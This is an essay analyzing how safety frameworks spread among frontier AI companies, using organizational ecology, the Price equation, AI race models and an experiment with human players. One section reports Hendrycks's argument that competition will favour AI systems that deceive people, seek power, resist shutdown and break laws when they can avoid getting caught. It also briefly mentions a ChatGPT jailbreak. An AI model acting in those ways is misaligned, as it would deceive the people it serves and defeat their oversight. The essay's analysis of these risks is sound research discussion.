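# Organizational selection and the spread of safety practices among frontier AI developers

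## AI companies as a population: selection, copying and revision

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since September 2023, several have published safety frameworks, policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. They have revised these documents many times, sometimes adding detail and sometimes weakening earlier promises, while competing for customers, staff, money and computing power.

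Economists and sociologists study this kind of change by treating firms as a population, an approach they developed on older industries. A practice is anything a company does repeatedly that another could copy, such as a test, a published report or a rule for release. It can become more common because the companies that follow it outgrow the others (firm-level selection) or because companies change what they do by copying, learning or retreat (within-firm change). Observers of the AI industry disagree about whether the two processes together push developers towards safety or towards capability at the expense of safety.

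### Which companies count

The population is very small. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France. The Institute chose them using a public leaderboard of models from 11 April 2026, checked which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research. A strict reading of "at or near the highest level" would therefore include fewer than nine companies, and which companies narrowly qualify changes with every major release.

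Selection requires variation, and the nine companies differ a good deal. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), and Mistral the lowest, an F (0.33). With so few companies, one firm's policy change can move the industry average, and a pattern across the group may result from only two or three decisions.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Only five come from companies in the Future of Life Institute's group: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The others come from Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Within its group, the Institute found no published framework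 at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral among the companies that had promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI but had not yet produced one.

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would make severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, is the point where a model could give real help to a novice with only basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Its "Critical" threshold is the point where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The most common dangers across the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR found thresholds of this kind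 in nine of the twelve frameworks. Most companies define them in words, though xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

If-then commitments link safeguards to the thresholds. If a model shows a stated dangerous capability, stated protections must be in place before work goes on. Some protections guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could use to run a stolen copy. Others restrict what users can get the released model to do. OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm to be ready before release for models at its High level, and while the model is still in development at its Critical level. The most demanding part of a framework is what must happen if the safeguards are not ready. Nine of the twelve companies stated conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

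The remaining elements cover governance: who decides, how often staff run the tests, who checks the work, and how the company may change the document. All twelve frameworks address accountability and future revisions. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that step, a model can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. These counts show only whether an element is present, so two companies counted as having "accountability" may have promised very different things. The counts also describe the documents as of late 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR compared.

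### Where the population view comes from

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) challenged the textbook assumption that firms choose the action that maximizes profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and these spreads overlap, so no rule can tell a manager which choice will turn out best. Alchian therefore looked at results and ignored motives. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where travellers will still be moving a day later, even though no traveller planned a route.

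In his wage example, which is closer to the present subject, wages rise and every employer, when asked, says that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour still have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour even though no firm adjusted. In the same way, an industry could become more or less careful even if each company in it kept its habits. The outcome would depend on how the safety cost, meaning the speed, money or product quality that a company gives up by following a safety practice, compares with the trust or sales it gains from the practice.

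Two features of Alchian's argument limit what it can show about AI. First, success in his account is relative, as in a race where the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Competition therefore does not determine how careful an industry will be. If every developer were slow and thorough, the quickest of them would still come out ahead. Second, a firm can survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival therefore does not prove that its methods work unless one knows how many firms started. Nine companies and a few years of data are weak grounds for crediting a company's growth to its safety policy,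 or to its lack of one.

Alchian also gave imitation a large role. When managers cannot calculate the best action, they copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, and these practices become conventions, such as customary price markups or standard accounting ratios. Copying is rarely exact, and some imitators profit from an accidental difference, which others then copy. He treated imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

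Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that Alchian had not explained how a firm's methods carry over from one year to the next. If a firm does well one year by accident and behaves differently the next, its survival does not preserve the behavior that made it successful. Poor methods can also persist where competition is weak. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter argued that firms preserve their methods through routines, which are regular ways of doing things, held in the habits and roles of the staff, that continue even when people leave. Harré (2025) repeats the comparison of routines with genes in *From Firms to Computation*, but adds that organizations also pass knowledge sideways to one another. In an AI company, the relevant routines include the tests that staff run before each release and the meeting at which somebody has the authority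 to refuse it. A published framework at best describes such routines, and a rival can copy the framework without acquiring them.

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Hannan and Freeman proposed that organizations have enough inertia to justify models of competition and selection, as an alternative to the usual picture of organizations adapting to their surroundings. The classical claim of the field that followed, organizational ecology, is that organizations change little once founded, so a population changes mainly because new organizations open and old ones close (Singh and Lumsden, *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, 1990). In 1984 Hannan and Freeman explained why inertia might itself be an advantage. Modern societies favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability depends on a structure that reproduces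 itself from day to day, and a structure that does this well is hard to alter. It also becomes more reproducible with age, which would explain why old organizations fail less often than new ones. Hannan, Polos and Carroll later formalized the argument, and in their version the typical level of inertia in a group of organizations presumably rises over time.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, and five of the nine date from 2026. Such frequent revision makes safety frameworks look like a poor fit for Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia, but the theory concerns the structure of a company, which is much harder to change than a policy document. The version numbers also don't show whether daily work changed with each revision. Ecologists had widened their view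 by 1990, when Singh and Lumsden treated the rate at which existing organizations change as a third subject alongside founding and failure. This third subject is the relevant one for AI developers, because nine companies over three years provide too few openings and closures for the field's demographic methods.

If companies do copy, the outcome depends on whom they copy. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out the theory for human culture in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People may copy the successful, the prestigious or the majority. Copying the successful is a good rule of thumb, but it also spreads traits that had nothing to do with the success. Copying the prestigious has the same flaw, and prestige can outlast the achievements that earned it. Boyd and Richerson called copying the majority conformist when people adopt a common practice more readily than its share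 of the population would predict. Under conformist copying, common practices become universal and rare ones vanish, whatever their merits.

These biases lead to different forecasts for AI safety. If developers copy commercial success, the effect on safety depends on which company is most successful and how careful it is. If they conform to a majority, it depends on which group they compare themselves with. Five of the Institute's nine companies have published a framework, but none of the three Chinese companies has, so conformity would not lead a Chinese developer to publish one if it looked mainly to its neighbours. A company may also copy a practice to look legitimate, with little interest in what the practice achieves.

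### Companies, practices and AI systems

Selection in this industry can act on companies, practices or AI systems, and arguments about AI often fail to distinguish them. It acts on companies when customers and investors move from one developer to another, on practices when developers adopt one way of testing or reporting and drop another, and on AI systems when developers retrain or retire some models and users settle on others. Harré treats AI agents inside firms as units that replicate under selection for accuracy and profit, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that competition will favour AI systems with selfish traits.

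Companies, their safety practices and their models can change independently. A practice may spread through the whole industry while the company that invented it declines, and a company can flourish while rivals copy none of its safety practices. The number of published frameworks rose from one in September 2023 to twelve by December 2025 because existing companies adopted a new kind of document, which did not require any company to grow or fail. The spread of safety practices among developers concerns companies and practices; the evolution of models is a separate subject with its own literature.

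### The Price equation

A formula from population genetics, named after George Price, separates firm-level selection from within-firm change. Give each company a safety score *z* and a growth factor *w*, the number by which its size multiplies over some period. Take all averages weighted by market share at the start. The change in the industry's average score is then:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

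Here z̄ and w̄ are the average score and average growth factor, and Δz (without the bar) is the change in a company's own score. The first term, Cov(w, z), is firm-level selection. It is the covariance of growth with safety, which is positive if safer companies tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The second term, E(w·Δz), is within-firm change. It is the average of the companies' own revisions, weighted by their growth factors.

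An invented industry of three companies shows how the terms can pull apart.

| Company | Market share | Safety score | Growth factor | Revision | New share | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 35 | 2 | −5 | 0.36 | 30 |
| B | 0.30 | 50 | 4 | −10 | 0.43 | 40 |
| C | 0.20 | 20 | 3 | +5 | 0.21 | 25 |

The average score at the start is 0.5 × 35 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 36.5, and the average growth factor is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.8. The covariance is the average of growth times score (107) minus the product of the two averages (2.8 × 36.5 = 102.2), which is 4.8. Dividing by 2.8 gives about +1.7 points from firm-level selection. The second term weights each revision by share and growth: 0.5 × 2 × (−5) + 0.3 × 4 × (−10) + 0.2 × 3 × 5 = −14. Dividing by 2.8 gives −5.0 points from within-firm change. The industry average therefore falls by about 3.3 points, from 36.5 to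 33.2, which matches the average calculated from the new shares and scores in the table.

Company B is the safest of the three at the start and at the end, and it grows fastest. An observer who watched only the market would see that growth goes with safety but miss that the industry becomes less safe. The revisions average −4.5 when weighted by starting shares, but −5.0 once growth is counted, because B weakens its safety practices most and its growth gives that change more weight. If B had given up two points instead of ten, the industry average would have risen slightly.

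The equation holds for any numbers and does not explain them. Harré, who uses a version for groups nested inside organizations, points out that covariances imply nothing about causes. If safer companies grow faster, the reason could be that customers value safety, or that well-funded companies can afford both safety and growth. The second term combines copying, independent learning, legal pressure and retreat under competition, and only evidence about particular decisions can distinguish them. A company that closes has a growth factor of zero, but a newcomer has no earlier score, so its arrival needs a further term. Analysts must also choose a measure of size, such as revenue, users or computing power, because a company might gain on one and lose on another.

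The Future of Life Institute's index gives real companies overall grades. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, the grade fell for four of the eight companies covered in both (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek), rose for Meta, and did not change for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. Taken at face value, within-firm change was negative at more companies than it was positive. This is weak evidence because, between the editions, the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. A grade is also a judgement about a company's conduct and disclosures, not a measurement of the risk its models pose.

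### Where the three views part

One view of the industry is that competition rewards capability, so that a careful company either falls behind or stops being careful. Another is that safety-minded leaders pull their rivals up, because a practice that one company has shown to be workable becomes hard for the others to refuse. On the third, companies take up practices for the sake of legitimacy, and what the practices achieve has little to do with it. Their holders would give different answers to five questions:

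- Do companies copy one another's safety practices at all? Similar documents could also come from companies answering the same governments and taking the same advice. The case for leadership depends on real copying.
- When a practice spreads, does its content survive? If companies copy for legitimacy, the document should travel better than the demanding clauses inside it, and better still than the conduct it describes.
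- Do commitments hold when rivals do not match them? Believers in competitive pressure expect them to give way, and to give way first where the safety cost is highest.
- Do safer companies grow faster? This is the sign of the covariance in the Price equation. It could be positive, as in the example, without settling the matter.
- Is any of it fast enough? Safety practices could improve every year and still fall behind if the capabilities of the models improve faster.

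## The case that competition favours capability over safety

On this view, it makes little difference whether managers at a frontier developer sincerely want to be careful, because rivals that take fewer precautions will overtake them or force them to do the same.

The broadest version of the argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Retention requires only some similarity between versions, so it can happen through imitation, without genes or parents. Where all three conditions hold, traits that help their bearers spread become more common, whether or not anyone approves of them.

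Hendrycks's argument is mostly about AI systems, which vary because developers build them for different users and tasks. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs, data and training methods. Some systems spread faster because customers prefer them and other developers imitate them. Hendrycks concludes that the systems that spread most successfully will tend to deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown.

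In his argument, the pressure comes from companies. In his scenario, some companies instruct their AI systems never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The second group's systems have more options, so they do better whenever breaking the law would be profitable. Managers check a system's work at first but stop after months or years without an error, because checking costs money. Companies that resist these changes lose ground to companies that accept them. One can accept this account of companies and still doubt that AI systems will evolve into power-seekers.

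The three conditions plausibly hold for the companies too, but they only ensure that selection can operate. They don't determine the sign of the covariance in the Price equation, which will be negative only if safety practices cost a company more than they earn it. Hendrycks grants that companies have some economic incentives to make models safer, but claims that the desire for performance outweighs them.

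His evidence is the history of the technology. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Performance rose at each step and transparency fell. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property for a better technique, but weaker evidence about the practices in safety frameworks. Deep Blue's transparency was a by-product of its design, whereas a company adds tests and release rules on purpose and can keep them when the technique changes.

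In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the spread of farming as a much older example. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen that outcome.

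Assadi also concedes that selection needs time to work on institutions, and that when technology changes quickly, the conditions that favoured a practice can disappear before it has spread. He thinks this is one reason so many apparently disadvantageous practices survive today, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power. A disadvantageous release rule might likewise last through several generations of models before it visibly harmed the developer. If competition is already making AI companies less careful, it is probably doing so more by changing what careful companies decide to do than by shrinking them. The formal models of AI races are about those decisions.

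### How careful a team chooses to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

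A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, so a team gains less ground by dropping its precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *e* times its safety level. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(*en*), with a maximum of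 1, so safety falls as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) rises.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. That is the most care it can take without making it worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

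| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team had taken full precautions, so the teams give up safety without changing the order in which they finish. Alchian's point about relative success also applies here, with a worse result, since each team speeds up only because the others might.

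The table's pattern has exceptions for both information and the number of teams. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a race in which teams know one another's capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. When skill matters much more and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.

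*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes the danger of information about rivals' positions to a strong assumption, that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In its two-player model, luck also affects who wins. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. When a small lead no longer guarantees victory, the first effect is often larger, and the race is then safer with open information. Frontier developers know a good deal about one another's released models, but less about those still in development. Whether more openness would help depends on how much a narrow lead is worth, which Emery, Park and Trager did not measure.

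### When developers copy whoever does best

Teams that calculate an equilibrium are a poor picture of managers who, as Alchian argued, cannot work out their best action and imitate success. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replace the calculation with copying. Their population has 100 developers who meet in pairs to run races. A race lasts *W* rounds, and in each round a developer acts in one of two ways:

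- Safe: it pays a cost for precautions and moves at speed 1.
- Unsafe: it pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, which is greater than 1.

In each round, the two developers split a modest income in proportion to their speed, and whichever finishes first takes a much larger prize, *B*. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one that plays Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. An Unsafe developer may also be found out in any round, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round.

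Some developers always play Safe and some always play Unsafe. Others follow a conditional strategy, in which they start Safe and then repeat whatever their opponent did last. From time to time a developer compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the difference is the other's payoff minus its own. The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the chance of copying is one half whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, a developer copies someone who earned 10 more with probability 73%, and someone who earned 10 less with probability 27%. Poor strategies can therefore spread by mistake, and developers occasionally try a strategy at random. The researchers then work out how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

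The results depend on the length of the race. In a short race the prize dwarfs the income from each round, so the other terms hardly count. Measured in units of *B*/*W*, the average payoffs per round are then approximately:

| | Against Safe | Against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe earns | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

A population of Safe developers does better than a population of Unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. When developers copy one another, Safe play takes over an Unsafe population more easily than the reverse only if the Safe row of the table adds up to more than the Unsafe row, which requires the stricter condition *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

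The two boundaries create three regions. When *s* = 1.5, a developer that skips precautions is 50% faster. If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, developers do better as a group by playing Unsafe, and copying leads them there. Above about 78%, Safe play is better for the group and also spreads. Between 33% and 78%, the group would do better with Safe play, but copying leads it to Unsafe. At *p* = 60%, for example, two Safe developers earn 0.5 each and two Unsafe ones earn 0.3 each. But when an Unsafe developer meets a Safe one, the Unsafe developer earns 0.6 and the Safe one earns nothing, so others copy the Unsafe developer until everyone earns 0.3.

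The middle region contains two different problems. Up to about 67%, an Unsafe developer surrounded by Safe ones earns more than they do, so even in a fully Safe population, developers are tempted to switch. Between 67% and 78%, it earns less, so a Safe population would have good reason to stay Safe, but an Unsafe population would struggle to become Safe because no developer wants to switch first. Credible assurances between companies could solve the second problem, but would not remove the temptation to switch to Unsafe below 67%.

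A developer that uses the conditional strategy still loses a short race to an unsafe opponent. Repeating the opponent's last move is a well-known way to sustain cooperation in repeated games, because a player who cheats soon loses the other's cooperation. In a short race, however, the conditional developer falls behind by playing Safe in the first round. Switching to Unsafe afterwards only matches the opponent's speed, so the opponent keeps its lead and takes the prize.

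In a long race, the prize is so distant that ordinary income matters more. Speed stops mattering, the chance of exposure becomes important, and Safe and conditional strategies prevail over a wide range of risks. Han and colleagues find some long races in which developers are too careful and a regulator should encourage risk-taking. That advice depends on measuring collective benefit as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. Including that harm would also lower the 33% boundary and so widen the region in which competition leads to the wrong result.

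How much competition favours capability over safety depends largely on whether frontier developers are in a short race for a decisive prize or a long contest for customers. Their beliefs about this may matter as much as the truth, since a company that expects a decisive prize will behave as though there is one.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a similar game in pairs, as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned the player more in every round, whatever the opponent did. The game ran for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points,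 and tied players split them.

Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out their earnings from the game. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

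The researchers' two main preregistered predictions both failed. Participants played Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results departed from their model. Their account of that group is inconsistent. A figure caption says Unsafe play was higher at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but the regression estimates indicate the opposite.

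The support for the competition view comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64 in the two fullest regressions, enough to raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65% for someone who had just played Safe. The preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, produced a coefficient of only 0.28, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

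The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants who were behind tended to play Unsafe more in rounds after both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048, against p = 0.11 in the other). Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates run slightly in the opposite direction. Winners had played Unsafe more often than losers, but this is almost inevitable in a game where Unsafe choices move a player faster.

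Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a copying model to the results. They added a strategy that opens with Unsafe and then repeats the opponent's last move. When selection was strong, always playing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy did best at 60%, and the same strategy opening with Safe did best at 90%. But the model matched the participants most closely when selection was very weak (β = 0.01). At that value, a 50-point advantage raises the chance of copying from 50% to only 62%. The participants' behaviour was therefore much noisier than the model's logic alone would produce.

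The most striking result may be that people took no more care when mutual recklessness cost them most of their expected earnings than when it cost them about half. The prediction that they would take more care was one of those that failed. If managers are similar, warnings about the size of a risk will do little by themselves. Participants may also never have worked out what the percentages meant for their earnings, which a company with a risk department would be able to do.

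### How well the models fit AI companies

Two players are too few to represent an industry, but modelling larger groups strengthens the case. Han and colleagues find that with five teams in each short race, the upper boundary rises from 78% to 94% while the lower one stays at 33%. For nine teams, the number of companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the same formula puts the upper boundary at 97%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one team that plays Unsafe, and one is enough to take the prize from the rest.

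Other simplifications are harder to fix. The long-run results describe a population of 100 that has revised its strategies many times, whereas a handful of AI companies have had about three years to revise theirs. The payoffs also stay fixed throughout a race. Han and colleagues acknowledge that public distrust or discoveries of unsafe conduct might slow the whole field, and that reaching very general AI may take several races on different timescales. Any of these could turn a short race into a longer one, where safety does better.

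In the experiment, only the player who took a risk bore it, whereas a serious AI accident would also hurt rivals and the public. Han and colleagues tried a version in which the Safe opponent also loses some or all of its payoff in a disaster. The boundaries for short races did not move, because a Safe developer that has already lost the prize has little left to lose. Emery and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk and found that the danger grew as those precautions counted for more. This is because laggards cut more corners than leaders, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's care. By keeping risk private, the experiment probably understates the danger in the industry.

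Laboratory participants are very different from company boards, which have lawyers, reputations and months to decide. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their race is short and stylised and leaves out regulation and reputation. In partial defence, they point out that participants in many repeated cooperation experiments also respond to an opponent's last move, and that attitudes to risk predict behaviour poorly there too. This suggests that their participants were not unusual, but it does not establish that executives behave the same way.

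Critics could also fairly object that safety never helps a company sell anything in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race or in the experiment. It can in Han and colleagues' copying model, where customers abandon an Unsafe product when they learn it is unsafe, and a Safe rival can then take the whole market for that round. In short races this does not change the outcome, even if customers stay away for many rounds, because the final prize is so much larger than any sales. In long races exposure can be enough to make Safe play win. The models assume a value for how strongly customers reward safety, and estimating the real value would require market evidence.

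Real developers are also unequal. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are known, a leader far enough ahead takes full precautions and the second team has no reason to cut corners. The danger arises when the top teams are close. The view can therefore predict more specifically that companies will give up the most safety when a rival is right behind them, and that the weaker ones will take larger risks.

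Companies might also slow down or speed up one another directly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a Safe developer that can give up some of its own speed to slow down an Unsafe rival or speed up another Safe developer. It could slow down a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, and speed up another developer by lending it staff or knowledge. If a sanction reduces both sides' speed by the same amount and is strong enough to bring both to a standstill, Safe developers who use it prevail throughout the middle region, but only because they are willing to halt their own work as well as their rival's.

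Punishment may also suppress fast development where the risk is low and the group would have gained from it. Rewards avoid this problem, and in several scenarios they made development faster while keeping it safe. But a company can reward only rivals that are already careful, so when most of the industry has stopped being careful, there are few left to reward.

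## The case that safety-minded leaders pull rivals up

On the view opposed to the race models, a leading company can change the disadvantages and rewards of caution, which those models fix in advance. By adopting a safety practice and continuing to sell good models, it shows that the practice is commercially viable. Staff, customers, journalists and governments can then ask its rivals why they have not done the same. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In terms of the Price equation, the claim is about change within firms, so it doesn't require the safest company to grow fastest.

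Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this idea. According to Fortune (2025), he contrasted companies competing to build safer systems with companies competing to release products as quickly as possible, and hoped that Anthropic's scaling policy would set an example. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic published the first such policy and the other companies "all followed suit" within months. He also acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows a rival that has done something well.

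Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, describes a different mechanism in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If companies can build and release powerful models only with strong safeguards in place, a company that can stop users from extracting weapons advice can release its model, while a rival that can't has to wait. Good safety engineering then makes a company faster, whereas in the race models caution only slowed it down. But this works only among companies that keep such commitments, or where the law binds all of them. It therefore depends on rules that most of the industry follows, while Amodei's mechanism depends on an example and an audience.

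Either way, the leader has to carry out the practice itself. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, said it had originally hoped the policy would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. The main success it cites is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against the theft of model weights and against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, Anthropic developed classifiers that screen what users type and what the model answers. It switched the safeguards on in May 2025 and says their cost was reasonable, but gives no figure.

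### The channels of influence

Before anyone has tried a safeguard, rivals can plausibly say that it would ruin the product. A company that shows the safeguard is feasible removes that excuse. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since added bioweapons classifiers similar to its own. But Anthropic also says that its higher standards might be impossible to meet without collective action, and it cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A leader can't demonstrate a safeguard that it is unable to implement, so its example should do more to spread moderate safeguards than the stricter ones that the most dangerous models would need.

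Reputation and recruitment depend on what outsiders can see, and a journalist can compare two published policies much more easily than two security teams. Researchers choosing an employer may know more, and some care a great deal about safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that technology company employees had already shown concern about the social effects of what they build. Commitments also create jobs for such people. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams, including security and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), had to greatly increase hiring to be ready for ASL-3.

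Staff who move can take with them routines that a published policy leaves out, but the company they leave may become less careful. Amodei says that he and his cofounders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 partly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Their departure produced a safety-minded competitor, Anthropic, but also took safety-minded people out of OpenAI. It is hard to tell from Anthropic's founding alone whether OpenAI became more or less careful as a result.

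The case for customer demand comes from the economics of product safety, in which buyers who prefer safe products and can recognize them will pay less for unsafe ones. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI can recognize them, since even specialists struggle to measure how safe a model is. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that keeps its data private, but much less to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Customer demand should therefore favour practices that protect customers, but many of the risks in safety frameworks fall on other people.

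Companies can also work through shared bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. When the Forum published its report on safety frameworks, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had a framework, and the dangers these covered overlapped. The Forum supports voluntary exchange of information and common methods of testing. It has not settled whether a company should measure risk against a fixed standard or against what rivals' models already make possible. A fixed standard could handicap careful companies, but measuring against rivals' models could let risk rise a little with every release. A shared body could therefore lead its members to agree on a weaker standard as well as a stronger one.

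Experience in older industries suggests that such bodies need outside enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

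Finally, legislators can copy a practice that companies have already tried. Anthropic credits the voluntary frameworks with helping to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It had also hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. Once its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

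Each channel should leave its own kind of evidence:

| Channel | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of feasibility | Rivals adopt a practice after one company has run it at modest cost | Rivals adopt it before anyone has run it, or ignore it afterwards |
| Reputation | Rivals improve what outsiders can compare, especially after criticism | Bad ratings and press coverage change nothing |
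| Recruitment | Companies tighten practices after losing safety-minded staff or candidates | People leave and practices stay the same |
| Business customers | Buyers write a practice into contracts, and suppliers without it lose sales | Buyers choose on price and capability alone |
| Movement of staff | Unpublished routines appear after people who ran them elsewhere arrive | Only the published parts appear, whoever the company hires |
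| Shared bodies | Members' practices converge faster than those of similar outsiders | Members and outsiders change at the same pace |
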